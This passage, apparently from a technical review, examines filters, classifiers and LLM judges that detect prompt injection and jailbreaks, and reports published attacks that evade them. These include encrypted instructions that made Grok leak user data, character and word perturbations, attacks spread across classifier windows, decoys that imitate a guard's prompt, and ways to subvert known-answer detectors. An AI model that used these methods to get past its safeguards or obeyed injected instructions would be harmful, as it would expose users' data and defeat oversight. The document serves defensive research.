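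An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for text that is both effective and fluent. In the 2023 tests, the existing search method struggled to find such text, and its success rate fell. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes later methods that aim for low perplexity because many defences filter on it.

### Instructions that the filter cannot read

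In all these cases, the filter received the instruction in readable form. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack that uses encrypted instructions instead. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that carries these instructions along with the means to decrypt them. A filter that examines the page as static text finds only meaningless characters. But the target model can run code, and if it decrypts the text, it may follow the instructions.

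The researchers used this as an indirect injection against Grok, xAI's assistant. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location and chat history to an outside server without asking for confirmation. The researchers typed the attack into Google's Gemini themselves and obtained content the model normally refuses to produce, which makes that case a jailbreak.

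Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. By then the attack worked much less often against Gemini, but the researchers don't know whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) repeats this timeline but describes no independent test. Adversa published no success rates, so its account shows that the attack worked on live products but not how reliably. Adversa also sells a defence against such attacks, and as an outsider it could only infer what the two products' filters do.

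The check and the recipient process different messages, which is the same weakness that Ptacek and Newsham exploited in network monitors. Adding more phrases to a pattern list would not help, because none of them appear in the encrypted text. A classifier or an LLM judge that received only the encrypted page would have the same problem.

An operator could still write a rule against any encrypted text, since long random strings are easy to recognise. But Adversa AI advises reviewing encrypted material that comes with decryption instructions, and never blocking it automatically. The operator could also check again after the model has decrypted the instructions, when they are readable. When Adversa AI reproduced the Grok attack on a coding assistant, its own product stopped the attack at that point.

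### The case for rules

Rule filters have advantages over other checks, starting with speed. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, timed 75 hand-written patterns at under a millisecond per text, against a median of 49 milliseconds for the smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Corll also argues that the first check in a system should be predictable, easy to inspect and impossible to steer with a prompt. Pattern lists meet all three conditions because they always give the same verdict on the same text, an operator can find the pattern behind a false alarm and correct it the same day, and instructions in an email cannot change the rules a regular expression applies.

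Rules can also be very precise, meaning that most of what they flag really is an attack. Corll reports 99.2% precision but only 14.1% recall for the 75 patterns, on a test set with 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. The two percentages can't both come from this set, because 14.1% recall means 35 attacks were caught, and a single false alarm would then lower precision to 97.2%. Still, other tests also show few false alarms and many misses.

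The best evidence for rule filters comes from legal contracts, which are full of formal commands that can resemble attacks. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) wrote five patterns from publicly known attack phrases before looking at any results. The patterns wrongly flagged 2 of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 contracts from a public collection. None of the eleven trained classifiers in the study beat the patterns on both false alarms and recall.

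The five patterns caught only 22.2% of the attacks. Heimann and colleagues had inserted nine attack texts into many different contracts, and a pattern that matches a text in one contract matches it in all of them, so the patterns caught two of the nine texts. The texts ranged from blunt orders to clauses in ordinary legal language. Someone drafting a contract to deceive an automated reviewer would naturally choose legal language, even without knowing that a filter existed.

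A filter with a low false positive rate in one setting can have a high one in another. Munirathinam's patterns wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless texts in NotInject, but 11.3% of those in AgentDojo and 31.8% of those in AgentHarm, two benchmarks for models that use tools. He attributes the highest figure to the many legitimate administrative requests in AgentHarm, which use the same verbs and nouns as attacks. An operator can narrow the patterns until the legitimate requests pass, but any attack phrased like those requests will then pass too. This is less of a problem for rules where only a few forms of text are valid, as with a date field or an exact check on a model's output.

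## How do trained classifiers fail?

A classifier can catch wordings that nobody has put on a list. One trained on a thousand different orders to an AI assistant may give the supplier's sentence a high score even though no pattern matches it. But the classifier learns its rule for separating attacks from harmless text during training, so the rule depends on the examples the developer happened to have.

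### Learning from labelled examples

The developer usually starts with a small language model that has already learned the patterns of ordinary text, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score and then continue training on labelled attacks and harmless texts, a step known as fine-tuning. For a text with label y (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless text) and score s, the usual measure of error, or loss, is:

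L(s, y) = −[ y · log s + (1 − y) · log(1 − s) ]

The supplier's email, an attack with a score of 0.55, has a loss of 0.60. If training raised its score to 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.05. The harmless newsletter about prompt injection, with a score of 0.62, has a loss of 0.97. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

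The training loss depends only on the classifier's scores and the labels, so training favours any feature that separates attacks from benign examples, even if it is unrelated to redirecting a model. The classifier makes errors when it relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany attacks, when a new attack differs from the training examples, or when the target model can read something that the classifier can't.

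### Features that merely accompany attacks

Words such as "prompt" and "instructions" are common in attacks, but also in harmless writing about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how seven detectors handle such writing. One detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 on texts like its training data, but it blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that the researchers took from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary inbox would probably produce fewer false alarms.

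Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the detectors they had trained themselves, with five training runs for each neural network. No detector reached an F1 of 0.95 while blocking at most 10% of the difficult prompts. When they added harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training set, false alarms almost disappeared on test prompts of the same kind but mostly remained on the prompts from public collections. They think the networks had learned surface features, though they call this an interpretation.

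These errors are false alarms, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness. If a word raises the score and the attack works without it, the attacker can leave it out. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 100 malicious prompts and deleted the words that contributed most to a classifier's score. Every prompt then fell below the threshold, whereas deleting the same number of words at random did so only 13% of the time. The score therefore depended on very few words. But some of those words may have been essential to the attack, in which case the classifier was right to rely on them.

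### Attacks unlike the training data

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how much a classifier's recall can depend on its training data. The paper's classifier caught every test attack in two categories that were in its training data, but only 18.2% of 300 obfuscated attacks, a category the training data lacked. On the same test, version 2 of an open-source classifier from the security company Protect AI caught all 300 obfuscated attacks, but only 79% and 81% of the attacks in the other two categories.

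A classifier can miss a familiar kind of attack when it appears in an unfamiliar setting. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had near-perfect recall in most settings but caught only 43.5% of attacks that appeared in computer code, even though nobody had designed those attacks to evade it. An attacker who knows which public datasets a developer used can guess at such gaps without querying the detector.

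### Text that only the target model can read

A classifier receives text as tokens, and a small change to a word's characters can replace one familiar token with several rare ones. A small classifier trained on few examples of such text may miss the attack, while the target model, trained on far more varied text, may still recover the word.

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six guardrails, the vendors' term for such checks, using altered versions of 476 injection prompts from a public dataset. Twelve character-level methods changed how letters are written or encoded, with no feedback from the guardrail. Only the eight word-level methods were adaptive attacks. They estimated which words most affected the verdict, replaced or misspelled those words, and used the guardrail's responses to choose further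 changes.

The table gives the average over all methods of each kind. It leaves out Nvidia's guardrail, which covers only jailbreaks.

| Guardrail | Missed without any change | Evaded by character-level changes | Evaded by word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
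| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88% | 15% |

Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the guardrail classifies the altered prompt as harmless, so their figures can include prompts that it would have missed anyway. Azure Prompt Shield missed 72% of the altered prompts, but it had already missed 41% before they were altered. Almost all of Meta Prompt Guard's 70% miss rate was due to the changes.

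A guardrail's resistance to altered characters did not predict its resistance to altered words. Protect AI v2 was the best against altered characters but second-worst against altered words, while Vijil's guardrail rose from worst to second-best. The rank correlation between the last two columns is exactly 0 (1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones), although five guardrails are too few to establish a general rule. A developer who had tested Protect AI v2 only with altered characters would have thought it much stronger than it was.

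The averages also understate what an informed attacker could do. One character-level method evaded detection every time. Protect AI v2's average of 20% comes largely from the two methods, out of twelve, that worked well against it, and an attacker who knew this would use one of those two.

The share of prompts that would both evade a guardrail and redirect the model behind it is unknown. Hackett and colleagues placed the guardrails in front of GPT-4o-mini and did some checks on whether altered prompts still worked, but they published no success rate and called for more rigorous measurement. In one of their examples, a request for "sensitive" information about a patient became a request for "specific" information, which is arguably less of an attack. The vendors have also had time to respond, since the researchers notified them between February 2024 and April 2025.

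### Texts longer than the classifier's window

Small classifiers also accept much less text at once than the models they protect. Zhou and colleagues give the limit for Llama Prompt Guard 2 as 512 tokens, roughly a page, and that for the language model GPT-5.1 as 400,000. To check a long email, the developer cuts it into m windows, scores each one separately, and blocks the email if the highest score reaches the threshold:

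max(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ) ≥ t

A classifier that scores a long text one window at a time detects an attack if at least one window contains enough of it to score highly. Zhou and colleagues spread the words of an attack through a long text so that no window did. The target model receives the whole text and may still be able to reconstruct the instruction.

Of 5,000 malicious prompts from a public benchmark, Protect AI v2 flagged 1,311 in their original short form, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1,266, and the smaller version flagged 890. The table shows how many of the prompts each classifier had flagged then evaded it when each window contained very few of the attack's words.

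| Arrangement of the attack | Protect AI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words grouped together, meaningless filler | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Words spread out, meaningless filler | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Words spread out, prose from a novel | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Developers often let the windows overlap, so that an attack that one window cuts in two appears whole in the next. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, overlapping windows reduced evasion from 60.5% to 49.5% when the attack's words were close together. When the words were spread out, evasion stayed above 99%, because moving a window does not increase the number of suspicious words in it.

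Protect AI v2 withstood both arrangements when the filler was meaningless, but missed 92% of the attacks when the filler was ordinary prose. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats coherent writing as a sign that text is harmless. If so, the classifier fails both because its window is limited and because it relies on a feature that only correlates with harmless text.

The figures apply to a selected group of prompts, since at most about a quarter of the original 5,000 passed the first step. Some were doubtful attacks, such as a request for homework answers. The evidence about target models is weaker still. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the hidden request in all 200 texts the researchers gave it, but they counted specific refusals as identification, so this shows only that the model could read the request. They give six examples of obedience from two models with weak safety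 training, though one reply to a request about antibiotics discussed copyright law instead. All six were jailbreaks, and nobody tested whether a long email of this kind would divert an assistant from its user's task.

An operator could close this gap by giving the target model only as much text as the classifier can examine at once, but the assistant could then no longer summarise long documents. Zhou and colleagues also propose adding up weak evidence from neighbouring windows. In their one worked example, three adjacent windows score 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all well below the threshold of 0.5. Subtracting a background level of 0.1093 from each and adding the remainders gives 0.628, which is enough to block the text. However, several successful attacks listed in the same paper scored below 0.06, so they would add nothing to the sum and the new rule would miss them too.

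### Can retraining close the gaps?

A developer can add newly discovered attacks to the training set and retrain the classifier. Results from Protect AI's two versions, released five months apart, suggest that an update can help a great deal. Version 2 missed far fewer unaltered attacks than version 1, and the evasion rate for character-level changes fell from 77% to 20%. The rate for word-level changes fell less, from 95% to 68%.

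Munirathinam is more pessimistic and argues that a detector 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade with adaptive attacks. He infers this from other researchers' attacks on published defences and does not directly compare stronger and weaker detectors. Protect AI's improvement was also much larger than 10%, so both claims may be true.

Ordinary retraining always uses yesterday's attacks. A more ambitious method, adversarial training, puts an attacker inside the training loop. Researchers first developed it for altered images, and its goal is a min-max problem:

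min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ ∈ R(x) of L(s_θ(x′), y) ]

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, E for the average over the training examples, and L for the loss defined above. R(x) is the set of rewrites of x available to the attacker, and if x is harmless, the set contains only x. The inner part (max) finds the rewrite of each attack that gives the highest loss, and the outer part (min) adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those rewrites. Training alternates between the two steps because every adjustment moves the boundary and may create new weak points.

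If a developer could solve this problem exactly and get the worst-case loss close to zero, no rewrite of a training attack would evade the classifier. For images, researchers can define R(x) simply, for example as every version in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But for text, R(x) should contain every wording that still redirects the target model, and nobody can list them all. If the developer includes rewrites that no longer work as attacks, such as the price list without its extra sentence, the classifier learns to block harmless email.

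The search is also incomplete. Among billions of wordings, it returns the best rewrite it has found, x̂, whose loss can't exceed the true maximum:

L(s_θ(x̂), 1) ≤ max over x′ ∈ R(x) of L(s_θ(x′), 1)

Training reduces the loss on the attacks that the search finds, but the loss on the worst possible attack may stay high. Suppose the search tries only misspellings of the supplier's sentence. After training, the worst misspelling it finds might score 0.90, a loss of 0.11, while an untried polite paraphrase still scores 0.05, a loss of 3.0. The classifier would appear robust in the developer's own tests and still accept the paraphrase.

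Adversarial training therefore protects mainly against attacks that the inner search can find, and against others similar enough for the training to generalise to them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that training a classifier on their spread-out attacks might cause more false alarms on long harmless documents.

### When a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 experiment, AI agents were easier to hijack after training on a larger set of attacks. This can happen when the search for attacks keeps finding the same one. In the underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained agents, which are language models that use tools, to ignore injected instructions. They did not study stand-alone classifiers, but a developer who trains a classifier on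 automatically generated attacks depends on the same kind of search.

He and colleagues ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. They then trained copies of each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or by imitating its behaviour on clean data. Finally, they tested the trained agents with three kinds of attack not used in training. The researchers also built their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for working attacks that use a new strategy. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful test attack hijacked the agent.

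| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked after imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer from both models, but its collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for this pattern is mostly one result, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages would probably be lower on a typical set of tasks.

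PIPETTE-Red's collection of attacks was the largest and gave the best results every time, so size wasn't harmful in itself. He et al. attributed the difference partly to variety. Once an attack program finds a strategy that works, it tends to reuse it in new words, and thousands of rewordings may teach the agent to resist only that strategy. To test this, they scored how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. A language model graded the explanations, and the researchers did not check its grades against human judgement, so they don't claim that variety explains the whole gap.

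These results also provide some of the best evidence for adversarial training. The complete PIPETTE method, which adds a more detailed training procedure, cut the success rate of one search attack on GPT-OSS-20B from 92.5% to 10% across 40 tasks, with up to 248 tries per task. The attacker could observe the agent's actions after each try, but it was a small language model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. He et al. acknowledge that a larger attack budget might succeed more often. They also searched for training attacks only once, against the original model, so they could have missed weaknesses that appeared during training.

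### A recent classifier that claims robustness

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast local filter for harmful and jailbreak prompts. An existing language model with 33 million parameters converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, and a much smaller classifier turns the list into a score. The best version caught 95.9% of harmful prompts on the main test at a threshold of 0.25. The researchers then tried three families of jailbreak attack absent from the training data.

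The filter caught all 60 prompts with gibberish endings and all 100 encoded prompts, but it caught only 7% of the encoded prompts without a preliminary step that decodes this particular encoding. It caught none of the 60 prompts in the remaining family, which disguise a harmful request with a harmless-looking structure.

Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 disguised prompts and raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless ones. But they chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and their account of those scores is inconsistent. In the text, they put most of the scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would still have missed those prompts. The lack of false alarms is also surprising, because about 5% of the prompts the filter flagged in the main test, at the much higher threshold, were harmless.

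None of these tests was adaptive. The researchers list white-box attackers, paraphrasing and indirect prompt injection among the things they did not test, and they recommend the filter as one layer among several. The results are evidence that the filter is fast and has good recall on familiar kinds of prompt, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the decision boundary.

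In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran adaptive attacks against detectors that monitor the target model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. Their attacker had white-box access to both the model and the detector, and they counted an attack as successful only if it evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer. Against one earlier detector, HiddenDetect, attacks succeeded in 78% of attempts on one model and 90% on another. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it, but it needs access to the target model's internal activity, which an operator who rents a model through a web service usually doesn't have.

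## How do language models used as judges fail?

An LLM judge can assess an email by its meaning rather than by patterns in labelled examples, and the developer can also show it what the user asked for. Given the worker's request for a summary, the judge can detect that one sentence in the supplier's price list is meant to control that summary.

A judge's ability to follow instructions also makes it vulnerable. It must process the supplier's text to assess it, so the text can influence the verdict in ways that wouldn't work on a classifier. The text may cause the judge to accept it, or to assess a different, harmless part of the input instead. A judge can also fail without this interference if it shares the target model's weaknesses and misses the attacks that the target model obeys.

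### The case for judges

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model as a judge, prompting it to look for injected instructions in the data an agent retrieves. If the judge finds any, it quotes the text, and a program deletes the matching words so the agent can continue the user's task. The researchers tested this with a GPT-4.1 agent on the 629 attack scenarios in AgentDojo, using four standard attack wordings. They counted an attack as successful if any of the four wordings made the agent complete every step of the attacker's task.

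| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 22.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The judge's prompt strongly affected the weaker model, GPT-3.5, which missed 60% of attacks until the prompt included a definition of prompt injection. The definition also raised its false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. Model size also affected accuracy. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of harmless texts. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors.

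These excellent results contradict an earlier belief that prompting an ordinary model is a poor way to detect injection. But the four wordings were public and fixed, so the test was static.

### Persuading the judge

Researchers were already attacking LLM judges in 2024, mostly judges that grade the quality of answers. They showed that automated optimisation could find text that changes a judge's decision, and that a short phrase developed against one model could inflate the scores given by others. Judges that gave each text an absolute score were more vulnerable than judges that compared two texts. A prompt injection check belongs to the more vulnerable group because it assesses each email on its own.

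Persuasive language can also mislead a judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that it raised the scores of incorrect mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average. Larger judges were not substantially more resistant, and the effect persisted despite prompts designed to counter it. A shift of that size would change a block-or-accept verdict only for a text already near the threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold can try to write such a text. A maths grader may also be easier to sway than a judge whose prompt tells it to expect attacks.

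### Judging the wrong text

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes a failure in which the judge's standards stay the same but it applies them to the wrong passage. The paper tests safety guards, which are language models that check text for harmful content rather than for prompt injection. Like an injection judge, a safety guard receives the developer's question and the untrusted text in one stream.

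The attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds text that imitates the guard's own prompt and contains a harmless decoy passage. According to Kanwat, the guard grades the decoy and clears the whole input, so the request reaches the target model.

The main experiment tested Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters, and Kanwat registered the predictions in advance. Shieldstral passed all 75 requests with the added material, though it had flagged each of them when they appeared alone. It passed none when the addition was a plain instruction to disregard the request. In a follow-up on 39 requests, it passed all of them with a harmless decoy and none with a harmful one. If the attack worked by persuasion, the decoy's content should have mattered much less. With a decoy that the guard scored as slightly suspicious, 33% of requests passed, so the original request still had some influence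 on the score.

Kanwat then ran 52 variants of the attack against five guards. The percentages in the table count only requests that the guard flags when there is no attack.

| Guard | Requests flagged with no attack | Cleared by the best variant | Cleared with a harmful decoy | Cleared by instructions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 99% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 100% | 11% | 3% |
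| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 100% | 9% | 6% |

Kanwat picked the best variant for each guard after seeing the results, which overstates the attack's success rate. A variant chosen before the test still succeeded 72% to 100% of the time. Direct instructions alone rarely persuaded these guards.

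The explanation fits some guards better than others. ShieldGemma cleared about as many requests with a harmful decoy as with a harmless one, so it was probably not grading the decoy. Llama Guard 3 cleared 41% of requests when Kanwat added harmless text that did not imitate the guard's prompt. Kanwat tested only whether the guards accepted the text, not whether a target model would then have answered the request.

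Kanwat also tried to repair Shieldstral by training it to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. For a text c made up of segments s, the training target was

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s of f₀(s) )

where f₀ is the score from the original guard. A harmless decoy can't lower this target, because the harmful request still counts in full. On variants, decoys and imitation questions that the training had not included, the share of attacks that cleared the guard fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

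An attacker with score access still got past the repaired guard on 47 of 50 requests, using at most 300 queries for each. The search usually succeeded with an arrangement that was rare in the training data. For 26 of the 47, ordinary harmless text was enough, and the attacker did not need to imitate the prompt. Marking the start and end of the untrusted text with special tokens that an attacker cannot type reduced the total to 34 of 50, though Kanwat trained only one guard this way. A developer relying on the 1% figure would have badly overestimated the repair.

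### A detector that has to follow the attack

Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow injected instructions as the warning signal. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, developed the best-known version. The system first generates a random secret k, seven characters long in the researchers' tests. It then gives a detection model g the instruction d(k), which is to repeat the secret and ignore the text that follows, and attaches the email x. The system blocks the email if the secret is missing from the output:

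k ∉ g( d(k) ‖ x )

An ordinary model makes a poor detector because it may repeat the secret even when the email contains an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their detector to be more susceptible to injection, alternating between two steps as in the adversarial training of classifiers. They first searched for injected text that redirects the target model while the detector still repeats the secret. They then updated the detector so that it fails to repeat the secret on those texts but still repeats it on clean data.

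In tests on seven language tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam, Liu and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate near zero and missed at most 7% of attacks. They acknowledge that the method is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do the user's own task badly. For example, a supplier could distort the summary by putting false prices in the email, which would give the detector no instruction to follow.

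Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that the design has a more basic flaw. The attacker doesn't know the secret, but the secret is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. A detector that follows injected instructions can therefore follow one that leads it to output the secret, and the system then accepts the email. The researchers write the chance of missing such an attack as

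P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the chance that the detector follows the developer's instruction despite the attack, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the injected one. In an ordinary attack, ε₂ does no harm because the attacker's task has nothing to do with the secret. Once the attacker knows how the detector works, both do harm. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the detector more likely to follow injected text, which raises ε₂.

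The attacker in their experiments knew the wording of the detector's instruction, but had no access to the parameters of the detector or the target model and ran no automated search. For six of the seven attacker tasks, DataSentinel caught only 1.3% to 12.7% of attacks. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which was also the task used to train it. Many of the attacks also redirected the target model. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the target, the attack scored up to 89% on a measure that gives credit only when an attack evades the detector and the model then performs the attacker's task correctly.

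Choudhary and colleagues also conclude that the training made the detector worse, because the same model without it missed only 5% to 12% of these attacks. This is weak evidence, since without the training the model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts and so would have caught most attacks whatever their content. The trained detector's miss rates are still very high, though.

DataSentinel also performed poorly outside the tasks on which its developers tested it. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, it missed 49% of attacks, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it. Nasr and colleagues later broke it and eleven other defences. The critique applies only to detectors that must follow the injected text to work. Choudhary and colleagues recommend dropping that requirement, which would leave an ordinary judge that answers yes or no.

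### Shared blind spots

A judge may fail even if the attacker never thinks about it. For an attack to succeed,

P(success) = P(evades the judge) × P(redirects the target | evades the judge)

Suppose one text in ten evades the judge and one in ten redirects the target model. If the two events are independent, one text in a hundred does both. If the texts that evade the judge are exactly those that redirect the target model, one in ten does both, and the judge adds no protection.

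PromptArmor's results suggest that a model can recognise an injected instruction when a developer asks it to check for one, even if it would obey the same instruction in the middle of a task. GPT-4.1 followed the attacker in 54.5% of scenarios when it ran the agent, but missed only 0.1% of the same kinds of attack when it acted as the judge.

PromptArmor did much worse in a later test. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, used it as a baseline for their own defence, IntentGuard, with the same open-weight model as both judge and agent. A second language model wrote the attacks and revised them according to the agent's responses. These attacks succeeded against PromptArmor 66% to 67% of the time on two models and two benchmarks, compared with 72% to 100% with no defence.

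Blind spots shared by the judge and the agent could explain this result, but Kang and colleagues did not test a judge from another model family, so it may have another cause. Their version of PromptArmor may also have been weaker than the original. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, even fixed attack templates succeeded 26% of the time on AgentDojo, although Shi and colleagues had found that this model made almost no errors as a judge on the same benchmark.

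### How strong were the adaptive attackers?

PromptArmor's developers tested it with an adaptive attack. They used a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly modifies attack templates and keeps those that work best. The fuzzer received success rates as feedback but had no access to either model's internals. The five best templates together had a success rate of 0.34%.

The judge missed only 2.3% of the texts from this search, but the search probably found little of what a more capable attacker could. Targeting the defence produced worse attacks than a search against agents with no defence, which yielded texts that the judge missed 4.9% of the time. The adapted templates also redirected an undefended agent less often, 37% of the time rather than 70%.

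IntentGuard, which underwent a stronger test, uses no separate judge. As the target model reasons about its task, the system makes it list the instructions it intends to follow, and a program traces each one to its place in the input. If an instruction comes from an email or a web page, the system either asks the user to confirm it or hides the passage and runs the model again. Instructions in an email should raise no alarm if the model ignores them, and Kang and colleagues recorded no false alarms in tests without attacks.

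The attacker had full knowledge of the defence and the model's parameters. Two automated searches, one based on gradients, succeeded 4% to 6% of the time, no better than fixed templates. Attacks written by a language model that could see the target model's reasoning succeeded 9% to 11% of the time. Because this attacker gained from adapting, the result is better evidence of robustness than PromptArmor's 0.34%, even though the success rate is higher. The tests included no human attackers and no attacks trained by reinforcement learning. Under attack, Qwen3-32B carried out 10.9% of the instructions in the test without having listed them, a gap that a stronger attacker could target.

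*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defends against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The system compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks, and a language model then checks it against summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. Another stage checks the target model's answer, and the system adds any jailbreak caught there to its collection. With ChatGLM3-6B as the target, the input stage caught 93.1% of jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts and took an average of 6.8 seconds per prompt, which would be slow for a busy inbox.

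Chang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both weak. One added five stock injection phrases to existing jailbreaks to make the judge answer that it was uncertain. Detection fell to 85.9% at worst. The judge did not reliably give the intended answer, so the researchers attribute the drop to the phrases making the jailbreaks harder to recognise. The other attack replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 passed the comparison with stored jailbreaks, 48 passed the whole input stage and 20 produced a harmful answer.

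Before editing, 6.9% of the jailbreaks passed the input stage, compared with 3.3% after. The attacker had adapted only to the similarity score and received no feedback from the language model that made the next decision. The test shows that adapting to the score alone doesn't defeat GuardrailAgent, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who targets the whole system.

### Stronger judges and different model families

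One response to these failures is to use a better model. In the PromptArmor results, larger judges made far fewer errors on familiar attacks. Size seems to help less when the attack targets the judge itself. It gave little protection against persuasion in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, and the largest guard in Kanwat's benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard, was no safer than most of the others. That guard even receives its policy in a separate system message, which developers might expect to prevent the confusion. However, it has only 20 billion parameters, so a leading model might still do much better.

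Choudhary and colleagues expect known-answer detectors to become easier for an attacker to control as models get better at following instructions. The same improvement might help an ordinary judge if it makes the judge keep to the developer's question more reliably.

Another response is to take the judge from a different model family, so that it has different blind spots from the target. The attacker then needs a text that works on both models. Some texts can redirect models from different families. *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of instructions hidden in scientific papers to influence AI reviewers, found that one prompt worked every time on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 43% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the prompt did worse on Gemini because they had to guess part of that model's input format. They did not test the harder task of evading a judge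 in one family while redirecting a target in another.

A judge from a different model family may interpret a text differently from the target model, which is the kind of mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham exploited in network monitors. The operator would therefore replace some shared errors with new ones. This may still be worthwhile, because it can force the attacker to find out which judge is in use. Kanwat's attack in a generic format got at least 84% of requests past Llama Guard 3, but at most 18% past Qwen3Guard and 13% past gpt-oss-safeguard. After Kanwat adapted the format to each guard, the rates on those last two rose to at least 72%.

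## What happened when published defences were attacked on purpose?

Developers usually test their own defences, and they have little incentive to search hard for attacks that beat them. In March 2025, Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences that other people had published, and in October Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve. Both groups studied how each defence worked before choosing an attack for it. Their results are the main evidence for Munirathinam's claim that an informed attacker can evade any single-mechanism defence.

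### Eight defences and an attacker with full access

The eight defences that Zhan and colleagues tested act at different points. Three check the text that a tool returns to the agent, using Protect AI's classifier with a threshold of 0.5, an LLM judge that answers "Yes" or "No", or a perplexity filter. Four change what the target model receives, by adding a warning, putting delimiters around the tool's text, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing it. The last fine-tunes the target model on attacks it had resisted.

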